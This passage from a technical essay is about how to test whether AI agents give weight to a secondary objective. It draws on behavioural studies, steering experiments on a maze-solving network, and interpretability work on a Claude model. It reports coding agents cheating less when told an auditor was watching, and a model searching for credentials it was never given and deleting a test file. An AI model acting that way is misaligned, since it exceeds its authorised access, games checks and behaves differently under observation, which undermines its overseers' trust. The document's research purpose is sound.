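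Real agents also have habits, so a tie on R1 won't necessarily produce an even split. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for improving an existing policy with a weighted sum of objectives. It multiplies each action's old probability by an amount that grows exponentially with the action's weighted score. In log-odds, the old policy becomes a habit term h:

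log-odds = h + (ΔR1 + w·ΔR2)/T

An agent that picks the first-listed option 80% of the time may keep doing so even when the options tie. But if the tester compares two conditions that differ only in R2, h and ΔR1 cancel, leaving the effect of R2.

That effect depends only on the ratio w/T. A rise of 0.1 in log-odds could come from a weight of 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1 or a weight of 0.1 at a temperature of 1. To separate weight from temperature, the tester also varies R1. If one point of R1 raises the log-odds by 10 and one point of R2 raises them by 0.1, then w is 0.1/10, or 0.01, because the temperature cancels. If w is zero, the log-odds won't change with R2 at any temperature.

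Agents may also lapse, sometimes choosing without regard to the scores. An agent that picks at random between two options on 2% of trials will choose honest work on about 1% of trials through lapses alone, however low honest work scores. A tester who took any single sacrifice as proof of a weight would be wrong about this agent. However, lapses won't become more common when the user has more at stake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates lapses together with preferences, and also allows for inconsistent choice, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last action.

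### Reading the probability from the model

A tester can read the probability of each possible answer if they can run the model directly or if the provider shares those probabilities. When the model answers with a single letter, one call per condition may be enough to distinguish 50% from 52.5%, which would take thousands of trials if the tester could see only the answers. Abels and colleagues cite work by Buchanan and Foster that estimates models' attitudes to risk from such probabilities.

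The tester still needs many scenarios, because the effect of R2 will differ from one to the next. If the rise in log-odds averages 0.1 across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the tester needs about 200 scenarios, each run with and without a benefit to the user, for the same 80% chance of finding the effect.

Small shifts are harder to measure when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written several paragraphs in favour of an option, the probability of its final answer mostly reflects those paragraphs. The tester has to average over many sampled chains of reasoning, which brings back much of the sampling noise. Skipping the reasoning avoids this, but the model may choose differently without it. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods in four domains, using the same model and prompt content for both. Probabilities read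 directly ranked real outcomes more accurately than answers that followed a written rationale, and the gap was largest in the models with the most training on the task. The study measured accuracy, not how much a model cares about something, but the difference it found between the methods is a reason to test a reasoning agent with its reasoning switched on.

### Trade-offs in language models

An early experiment offered models points for accepting pain that existed only in the prompt. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues told nine models to maximise points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a "momentary feeling of pain" with an intensity from 1 to 10, so avoiding the pain meant giving up one point. Each model played 50 times at each intensity. In a control game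 without pain, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched when it was severe. LLaMA 3.1-405b did not switch as clearly, but each extra level of pain lowered its log-odds of choosing 3 by 0.86, the kind of gradual response a softmax policy would produce. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain at every intensity.

In a second game, option 2 brought pleasure instead. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always chose the points, however intense the pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suggest that these models may have no detailed representation of how strongly pleasure motivates, or that they have one but training for helpfulness overrides it. The experiment couldn't distinguish these explanations because choosing pleasure always meant giving up a point. A natural next test would have been to offer two options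 worth three points each, only one of them with pleasure. The number of runs was also a limit, since even 50 identical answers are compatible with a true exception rate of nearly 6%.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated weights and temperature together in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, using a model of human politeness. In the task, a speaker tastes a friend's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars, and chooses one of eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". Each description's score is a weighted sum of how informative it is, how kind it is, and how well it makes the speaker appear to balance the two in a certain way. The researchers shuffled the options for every query and fitted the three weights and the temperature to each language model's choices.

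The weights moved in the expected directions when the prompt told a model to be informative or kind. On data left out of the fit, the fitted values had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn values. Murthy and colleagues also followed open models through training on human preferences and found the largest changes in the first quarter. The method can't establish indifference by itself, because it starts by treating all values of each weight as equally plausible, including exactly zero. A researcher would also have to fit a version with the weight fixed at zero and see whether it predicted new choices equally well.

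Several studies from 2026 tested whether preferences measured in one setting predict behaviour in another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank 72 entities that could receive donations, then asked the models for donation advice. All five recommended the entities they preferred, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between preferences and recommendations. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn an entity a donation, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no clear effect. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

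These results look much like a tie test and a full-price test. When a user asks for advice on a subjective choice, being helpful doesn't favour either recipient, so even a small preference can decide the answer. In the reading task, acting on a dislike of an entity means giving the user a wrong answer. The rise from 88.9% to 89.5% is about 0.06 in log-odds, close to the shift in the worked example. Slama and colleagues suggest that preferences may be weak compared with helpfulness, or may be learned associations that produce consistent rankings but hardly affect action. The strong result for donations doesn't settle which explanation is right, because recommending an entity is very similar to saying one prefers it.

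The researchers found no effect on longer tasks in which the models used tools, but they had less data there. Each model had about 1,325 runs per condition on one set of tasks and 400 on the other. If we treat the runs as independent and assume a success rate near 50%, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 percentage points on the first set and 10 on the second. They would almost certainly have missed a difference of 0.6 points, the size of the one in the reading task.

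Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, used 43,960 questions that set one value against another, such as "legal justice" against "experience sharing". They gave each value a score, so that the difference between two scores predicted the log-odds that a model would favour one value over the other. The scores correctly predicted the outcome of new comparisons at rates from 62% for o4-mini to 88% for Grok-4. In longer conversations, the scores still predicted which value a model would express better than chance, mainly when the two scores were far apart.

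The researchers then rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, but this mostly failed to reduce refusals. They suggest that training can instil something like hard rules that override other values. The result doesn't show whether those values have no influence on refusals or are outweighed by a rule. Testing this would require requests close enough to acceptable that each model refused about half of them.

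The null result in Zhou and Ackerman (2026), *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, is harder to dismiss. They used the choices of seven models to infer how each ranked outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. The rankings predicted 94% of new choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the model ranked that outcome high or low. Three language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes.

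Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The tasks and judges could detect a difference. Urging a model to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, and calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, the entry beat one with no such consequence only 40.5% of the time. Writing well for a preferred outcome also served the user, so there was no obvious competing objective. The confidence interval includes 52.5%, the result that a weight of 0.01 produced in the worked example, so the experiment is good evidence against a strong incentive but can't rule out a slight one.

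A weight may also carry over between some settings and not others. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play three games about sharing costs or resources. Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't consistently predict play in the games. A model fitted to how they played one game had some predictive value for the others. If a questionnaire shows no weight, a tester should still look for one in situations where the agent has to act.

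### When an indifferent agent seems to care

Wording alone can change a choice. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt described the purchase in terms of pleasure instead of function. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest. In allocation games, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred equal splits, but hiding the social context moved them towards maximising their own payoff. To check for such effects, the tester should describe the benefit to the user in several ways. One version could leave it out of the instructions and let the agent discover it in a file. If the effect appears under only one wording, the agent probably gives weight to the wording rather than the benefit.

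A sentence about the user can also change a choice by drawing attention to the honest option. The control is a sentence with the same length, position and vividness but no bearing on the user's interests. Suppose an agent chooses honest work 10% of the time with no added sentence, 16% after a warning that the cheat will corrupt the user's payroll, and 15% after an equally dramatic sentence about the office coffee machine. The warning raises the log-odds by 0.54 and the irrelevant sentence raises them by 0.46, which leaves only about 0.08 to attribute to concern for the user. An even closer control is a warning that both options will corrupt the payroll. The prompt then has almost the same words, but R2 no longer favours either option.

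An option's label or position can affect whether a model chooses it. The Center for AI Safety runs every pair in its value rankings in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second option. Swapping labels works the same way. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models about two currencies of equal worth, Tenits and Tanas, and swapped which one people supposedly preferred. In one version the evidence for that preference was deliberately uninformative, such as a finding that people prefer 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. A tester can similarly swap the names of two files, only one of which matters to the user. If the agent still protects the same name, it was responding to the name. The question format is also worth checking, since Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, note that multiple-choice questions about values are vulnerable to small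 changes.

An agent may also behave well because it suspects a test. Ozer and Nti told some of their coding agents that a human auditor would review every file change. In unplanned analyses, this reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75% and by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%, but hardly affected DeepSeek or Qwen. An agent might respond like the first two models if an offer looks artificial enough to seem like a test. The tester should therefore compare high and low stakes for the user, both with and without signs of supervision. Concern for the user should affect choices in both cases, whereas concern about being caught may disappear when there are no signs of supervision. Researchers can also look for signs of suspicion inside the network.

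Running all these comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, an indifferent agent has a 64% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. The tester should name the main comparison in advance or require stronger evidence from each one, as Zhou and Ackerman did for their 28 combinations of model and task.

### When an agent that cares seems indifferent

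Most often, the test is too weak to detect an influence. Models chose a shortcut in only 2 of 136 answers to Ozer and Nti's first set of workplace dilemmas, so the researchers replaced the shortcuts with less clear-cut ones. This is the right kind of fix, because an influence that would be obvious when models take the shortcut about half the time can be nearly invisible when they take it about 1% of the time. An agent that almost always cheats poses the same problem. A test also needs a positive control, such as Zhou and Ackerman's instruction to make an effort, to show that it can detect a change when there is one.

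The agent may not have understood what was at stake. When pain was described in words, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it didn't recognise "excruciating" as worse. A tester can ask a separate copy of the model to rank the consequences before using them as stakes. The agent's probability estimates also matter, because a 1% chance of harm is a much smaller stake than certain harm. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would choose, then find the penalties for bad outcomes that best explain its decisions given those beliefs.

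High stakes can also trigger a separate rule, such as a learned refusal. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three quarters of the runs that mentioned "extremely intense" pain, and explained one refusal by saying it wouldn't encourage self-harm. Keeling and colleagues counted refusals as failures to maximise points. In a test of concern for users, counting refusals as ordinary choices could make a model seem to care when it doesn't, and dropping them could hide a real concern. The tester should report refusals separately and use stakes that don't resemble anything the model has learned to refuse.

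Averages can hide a weight too. Slama and colleagues found small effects in opposite directions in different models, and pooling the results would have partly cancelled them out. The same could happen within one agent whose weight varies between tasks, so the tester should check each kind of task separately.

If no effect appears after these checks, the tester can still calculate the largest weight consistent with the data. Suppose the upper end of the confidence interval for the shift in log-odds is 0.14, the benefit to the user was 1, and the temperature, estimated by varying R1, is 0.1. The largest weight is then 0.14 × 0.1/1, or 0.014. With a benefit of 100 and the same interval, it would be 0.00014.

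## Intervening inside a small network: the maze solver

When an agent keeps refusing, its choices can only lower the upper bound on a weight. An investigator who has the network's parameters can also change the internal signal for R2 while the network runs and check whether the action changes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network that guides a mouse through mazes. The network is tiny by current standards, which makes the steps easy to follow.

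Langosco and colleagues, who trained the coin-collecting agent that ran past its coins, also trained this network, which controls a mouse in a maze. It has 3.5 million parameters. It takes a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. Over 200 million steps of training in 100,000 mazes, the only reward came from reaching a piece of cheese, which always lay within the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When researchers later put cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it by and headed for the top-right corner. Here R1 is reaching the corner and R2 is reaching the cheese. Did the cheese still have any weight in the network's choices when the mouse passed it by?

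The network's training gives some reason to think so. Reaching the 5×5 block didn't earn a reward by itself, because the mouse still had to find the square with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues also trained a sibling network on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right square, so going there was enough to earn the reward. According to Alex Turner, who supervised the work of Mini and colleagues, this sibling never goes out of its way for cheese.

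### When the mouse goes for the cheese

In many mazes the cheese is on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which it favours. Mini and colleagues therefore kept only mazes with a decision square, a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They also dropped mazes with cheese in the 5×5 block. This left 5,239 of 10,000 randomly chosen mazes, and they ran the mouse once in each.

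The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The larger each of these was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The researchers are less sure about the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which didn't always help in a second set of mazes.

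A fixed weight could explain why the number of steps matters, since a longer walk reduces R1 more, but it less easily explains why the distance from the corner matters. In an example from the team's original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another maze it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther away. Suppose each square of detour subtracts one point of R1 and the cheese adds one point of R2. The weight w must then be at least 4 to explain the first choice and at most 2 to explain the second. No fixed weight fits both, so the weight seems to vary with the situation.

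But that conclusion depends on how we score R1. Suppose R1 measures how close the mouse stays to the corner, so the mouse loses 3 points by going to cheese 3 squares from the corner and 12 points by going to cheese 12 squares away. A fixed weight of 5 would then explain why the mouse goes to the first cheese but not the second.

Fixed weights do describe some similar networks well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross. They trained most of the agents in two stages, usually with a different target in each. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, with 100 runs for every pair. They assigned each object a score and assumed that the difference between two scores determines the log-odds of reaching one object first. Scores fitted to three quarters of the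 pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

But each of these preferences is an average over 100 runs, so a pull that varied with distance could still produce a stable score. The result is compatible with a varying weight in the cheese network. Brown and Young also found that agents kept favouring features of their first target even after a second stage of training stopped rewarding those features, which makes it more plausible that an unrewarded pull can survive training.

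### Swapping the location of the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers called channels. Each grid is 16×16, and each position in it corresponds roughly to a position in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven whose high values appeared at the cheese's position and moved with it.

A network can hold readable information that it doesn't use, so the researchers tested these channels with activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, the replaced part can be anything from a single neuron to a whole layer. Here the procedure was:

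1. Run the network on maze A with the mouse at the fork, and note the most probable action.
2. Run it on maze B, which has different walls, and save the values in the eleven channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, but overwrite the eleven channels with the values saved from maze B.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and check whether the most probable action has changed.

When the cheese in maze B was in a different place, the swap changed the most probable action in 40% of 200 mazes. In the control, the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and the action changed in 11%. The channels must therefore carry something besides the cheese's location, because otherwise the control figure should have been close to zero. The other 29 percentage points are the effect of moving the cheese signal.

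The difference was smaller when the researchers swapped channels at every open square of 30 mazes and averaged the change in action probabilities. For the cheese-tracking channels, the average change was 1.26% when the location of the cheese was random and 0.88% when it was the same. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese moved. The averages are probably low because they include many squares where the mouse has no real choice.

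One commenter on the original post asked why the team described channel 55, one of the eleven, as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only hold a belief about where the cheese is. "Belief" may well be the better word, but the swap is informative about w either way, because it changes how the options score on R2 without changing w. If w were zero in all these mazes, false information about the cheese would not change the mouse's route.

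A changed action could still take the mouse away from the cheese, so the direction matters too. Mini and colleagues set a single number in channel 55 to 5.5, at a position they chose, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In mazes without cheese, they then measured the average probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. On a ten-step route, that difference would roughly double the chance of walking straight to the square. Putting real cheese there worked even better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

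An intervention can also produce the expected action through a route the network doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They trained an algorithm to find the most effective swaps. On one task, with the more easily detected kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the algorithm's successful swaps worked mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units.

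Their check is to hold later units within the range they show on natural inputs that lead to the same output, and measure how much of the effect remains. The check is less reliable when each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. In the maze experiment, the swapped values came from real mazes, and no algorithm searched for values that would be effective, which should lower the risk. The value of 5.5 is more suspect because it was set by hand.

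### When a swap changes nothing

In 60% of the mazes, the swap left the most probable action unchanged. The cheese may still have influenced the network in these mazes. The new location may have been down the same branch of the fork as the old one, the channels the researchers didn't edit may still have encoded the old location, or the swap may have shifted the probabilities without changing which action was most probable.

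Experiments on larger agents show that a null result can be misleading. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) swapped activity in gpt-oss-20b between two grid worlds that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Swapping a single layer never changed the chosen action in 456 runs, but swapping all layers always did. General damage doesn't explain the all-layer result, because the action stayed the same in all 144 runs of a control where both worlds called for the same action. Anyone who had tried only single layers might have concluded that these positions didn't affect the model's choice.

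*STAGE* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a robot policy. Replacing the activity at one layer with activity for a different target moved the robot's action towards that target in only 37 of 100 cases. The paper explicitly declines to conclude that the policy ignores the information.

### Subtracting the cheese and adding it

Mini and colleagues also tried steering the network with what they called a cheese vector. With the mouse at its starting square, they ran the network on a maze and saved all 32,768 numbers in the layer that contains the eleven channels. They then removed the cheese from the picture, ran the network again, and subtracted the second set of numbers from the first to get the cheese vector for that maze. Finally, they put the cheese back and subtracted the vector from the same layer at every step the mouse took.

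At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector must reproduce the activity of a maze without cheese. The subtraction was not guaranteed to work at other squares, where the mouse's new position changes the activity, but across 100 mazes it substantially lowered the probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, which suggests that subtracting the cheese vector does more than disturb the network.

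In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few it didn't. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The subtraction therefore seems mostly to remove the R2 signal without changing its weight. The effect is still evidence that the weight is above zero, because hiding something with no influence wouldn't change the mouse's behaviour.

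Adding the vector had no effect on the probability of going to the cheese. This is surprising if the vector controls a single adjustable weight. Suppose that at some fork the cheese adds 2 to the log-odds of turning towards it and the corner subtracts 1, for a total of 1, or a probability of 73%. Removing the cheese's contribution would lower the probability to 27%, and doubling the contribution would raise the probability to 95%. The increase would be hard to see at forks where the mouse already turns towards the cheese 99% of the time, but should be obvious at forks where the mouse usually turns towards the corner.

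While the team was working on the original post, Grietzer suggested that the vector may mainly affect whether the network detects cheese at a given place, so adding it where the network already detects cheese may do nothing. If so, the null result reflects a limit on the R2 signal and is little evidence about w.

Turner also built a vector for the top-right corner. The mouse is more attracted to the corner when a path reaches the top-right square, so Turner edited a maze to include such a path and subtracted the network's activity on the original maze from its activity on the edited one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did nothing, the reverse of what happened with the cheese vector. In one maze, adding the corner vector at half strength had a minor effect and at full strength a large one. Five times full strength added little more, and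 twenty times sent the mouse down and left. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

Turner couldn't explain why each vector worked in only one direction. Perhaps both signals mainly indicate whether something is present. Subtracting the cheese vector would then hide cheese that is there, and adding the corner vector would make the network detect a path that isn't. Adding the cheese vector would do nothing if the network had already detected the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector would do nothing if there were no path to hide. If so, subtracting the corner vector should work in mazes that have a path to the top-right square, and adding the cheese vector should work in mazes without cheese. This explanation may not hold for every related network, because in one trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 block, adding the cheese vector increased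 cheese-seeking in one maze.

A steering vector can also fail because of how researchers built it. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) tried to make a small network prefer the upper of two routes to a goal. The network took the upper route 43% of the time without steering, and 41% with a vector built by subtracting average activity on the lower route from average activity on the upper one. A vector built from gradients, which measure how changes in activity would affect the probability of each action, raised the figure to 82%.

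The first vector failed because the network's activity at the fork is the same whichever way the mouse then goes, so the difference there is zero. Any difference comes from squares the mouse reaches after choosing. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it compares two pictures with the mouse in the same place. Without a positive control, such as another vector that does change the behaviour, a vector's lack of effect is weak evidence that the network gives something zero weight.

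### Outweighed or switched off

The swaps and subtractions show that the cheese influenced the network's choices in some mazes, but not that it did so in the mazes where the mouse ignored it. The 40% figure is an average, and the changes could all have come from mazes where the mouse had been heading for the cheese. When the researchers copied in channels from a maze whose cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored that location too. The later layers may have given the copied signal some weight, but less than the corner, or they may have given it zero weight in that situation, as in the toy network that computes R2 and then multiplies it by zero.

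One result is evidence that the pull of the cheese was outweighed rather than absent. In mazes without cheese, Mini and colleagues edited seven of the channels to attract the mouse to different squares. The edit worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner, but on average it made the mouse more likely to reach the target square at every distance they measured. However, the artificial signal may have been stronger than that of real cheese, and the edit may have had no effect in some mazes despite the average increase.

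A 2023 follow-up, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, weakened the competing pull instead. It found a channel near the end of the network that pushes the mouse upwards, and set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. In 15.7% of the mazes, the mouse found the cheese only with the channel set to zero.

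This would happen if the upward push had outweighed a pull towards the cheese. But a mouse that goes up less often will also reach the bottom-right corner more often by accident. The missing control is to zero the same channel in the same mazes with the cheese hidden, and count how often the mouse still reaches that corner.

The stronger pull may also suppress the weaker one inside the network, which is a third possibility. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found this mechanism in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. When a box had two equally good routes, the network first represented both, and then the slightly stronger representation suppressed the other within a few steps of computation. When the researchers cut the connections between the two, both stayed active. The maze network may not work this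 way, because the Sokoban routes led to the same goal and the Sokoban network repeats its computation in a way the maze network doesn't. Still, an investigator who looked only at the final layers could wrongly conclude that a suppressed pull had never existed.

An investigator could separate these possibilities by selecting forks where the mouse turns towards the corner and measuring the log-odds of turning towards the cheese in four conditions, with the cheese visible or hidden and the corner's pull intact or weakened. The effect of the cheese is the difference in log-odds between visible and hidden. Subtracting the corner vector won't weaken the corner's pull in most mazes, but zeroing the upward channel may do so at forks where the corner route goes up and the cheese route doesn't.

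| Explanation | Effect of the cheese, corner pull intact | Effect of the cheese, corner pull weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Outweighed in a sum | small rise in log-odds | about the same rise, which may now change the choice |
| Suppressed by the stronger pull | little or none | appears or grows |
| Switched off by the situation | none | none |

Suppose the log-odds of turning towards the cheese are −3 with the cheese hidden and −2.5 with it visible. Showing the cheese raises the probability from 4.7% to 7.6%, so the mouse nearly always goes to the corner either way. If weakening the corner's pull adds 2.8 to both log-odds, they become −0.2 and 0.3, and showing the cheese raises the probability from 45% to 57%. The cheese adds 0.5 to the log-odds in both cases, as it would if the network summed the two pulls. If the cheese adds nothing in either case, its pull is probably switched off at that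 fork.

The network's corner signal may control whether the cheese affects its behavior. Weakening that signal could then restore the cheese's pull, which would make it look as if the corner had been suppressing that pull. In that case, the investigator could trace the cheese signal through successive layers to find where its effect stops, and edit the activity there.

The investigator can read these log-odds directly from the network, but almost any change to the picture will move them slightly, so the investigator needs a baseline, which the sibling that never goes out of its way for cheese can provide. If hiding the cheese moves the main network's log-odds no more than the sibling's, and no more consistently away from the cheese, the investigator has found no sign of a pull at those forks. The investigator can then report the largest effect that the measurements don't rule out.

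## Reading and steering a large language model

Mini and colleagues could hide the cheese from the maze solver by editing a picture, but there is no object to erase when the consideration is harm to a user or a broken rule. A large language model's activity also mixes signals for many things at once, so an investigator has to find the signal for R2 before changing it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this on a model that had misbehaved during real work and published the results in its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the *System Card* (2026). The results come from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic believes that the behaviour became much rarer and milder in the final one.

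### Finding the signal

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A concept usually corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across many of these numbers, rather than to a single number. The pattern can be strong, weak or absent.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break the residual stream into such patterns. It approximates the list of numbers h as

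h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed list, each d is a direction, and each f is the amount of that direction. Training pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at a time, so for any one token nearly every f is zero. Each direction is a feature, and its f is the feature's activation. Researchers name a feature after reading the texts on which it is most active, so a name such as "unsafe and risky code" is their summary of those texts.

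An autoencoder can miss some of what a model represents. Anthropic trained one on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file, and at about 10% of tokens a different method found signs that the model was considering how a grader would react. No autoencoder feature showed this, perhaps because the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature.

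The other method was an activation verbalizer, a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic trained to write a short description of internal activity at one token. The descriptions can contain invented details, so Anthropic trusts a concept mainly when it keeps coming up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a later model, adds that a description shows only that the model associates the concept with its situation. The model may not be reasoning about the concept or acting on it. A network that writes code for extracting passwords may represent theft for the same reason that a person reading the code would think of theft.

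Anthropic then steered the model much as Mini and colleagues had steered the maze solver, by replacing h with h + αd while the model ran. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. Anthropic added the same vector at every token.

### Risk signals during risky actions

In one incident, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task. After the user objected that it had managed the task before, the model searched for credentials that nobody had given it. Features for security risks and for unsafe code were active during the search, and the verbalizer's descriptions included the word "risky". Anthropic found evidence that the model represented the search as unsafe or as crossing a boundary, but no clear evidence that it took the search to be wrong.

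Features for persisting after a failure and for trying a fallback were active too. Another feature, which responds to words like "jackpot", grew stronger as the search made progress. Anthropic speculates that the model's "desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighs its risk assessment". On this hypothesis, the model gives risk a small positive weight. Reading the model's features can't establish this on its own, because a network can compute a risk without using it.

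A feature for wrongdoing can also be active when the model has arguably done nothing wrong. In one training episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, yet a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered it. Anthropic worries that if training reinforces an act the model represents as wrong, the model may learn to disregard such representations elsewhere. That would reduce the weight the model gives them, but Anthropic doesn't report steering the guilt feature, so its weight in this episode is unknown.

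### Turning the signal up and down

Anthropic steered the "unsafe and risky code" feature on the transcript of the credential search and had the model continue the transcript many times. Strong amplification sharply reduced the searching, and the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Suppression also reduced the searching, but without refusals, because the model didn't consider the risky route and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

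If the feature only penalized unsafe actions, suppressing it should have made the search more common. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature makes the unsafe idea more salient, which can lead the model to act on it, but also carries a negative association, which at high strength engages a "guilt/refusal circuit" that can override the action.

Anthropic looked for the negative association by comparing the feature with directions for emotions, which it had found by contrasting the model's activity on stories about characters who feel them. The ten emotions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would rarely be that close. But squaring 0.13 gives 0.017, so any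 one of these emotions accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. Negative emotions also resemble one another, so the ten matches are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

Pushing the residual stream far enough in any direction may disrupt a long and delicate search for credentials, which could explain why pushes in opposite directions both reduced it here. Two details count against this explanation. The two directions changed the behaviour in different ways, and the refusals appeared well before the steering was strong enough to degrade the model's writing. Ruling it out would also require knowing how often a random push of the same size produces a refusal, and Anthropic doesn't report that control for this experiment.

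### From a refusal to a weight

The refusals can be evidence of a small positive weight w on R2. Suppose the risky route scores 10 on R1 and 0 on R2, the ordinary route scores 9 and 4, and multiplying the feature's activation by k also multiplies the gap of 4 on R2 by k. The model then switches to the ordinary route when w × 4k is greater than 1. If it first switches at k = 5, w is 1/20, or 0.05. Without steering, w would have to be greater than 0.25 for the model to switch, so the concern was present but outweighed.

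The published strengths can't go into this formula because Anthropic measured them as fractions of the average size of the residual stream, and the formula needs multiples of the feature's normal activation. The formula also assumes that the effect stays proportional to the signal down to the normal level, but a concern that has no effect at that level could still produce refusals when amplified.

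In an invented example with two agents, a is the strength of the feature, and its normal level is 1. The averse agent's log-odds of taking the risky route are −1 + 2a − a². The 2a term is the pull of having the idea in mind, and the −a² term is an aversion that operates at every strength. The reflex agent's log-odds are −1 + a when a is at most 1.5. Above that level, a refusal reflex subtracts 4 × (a − 1.5) from this.

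| Strength of the feature | Averse agent takes the risky route | Reflex agent takes the risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 1 (normal) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1, with the aversion or reflex removed | 73% | 50% |

Both agents take the risky route less often when the feature is suppressed or strongly amplified, much as Mythos Preview did. Only the averse agent gives the concern any weight in ordinary operation. An investigator who steered at strengths of 0, 2 and 3 couldn't tell the agents apart, but could at a strength of 1.1, where the averse agent would take the risky route 49.8% of the time and the reflex agent 52.5%.

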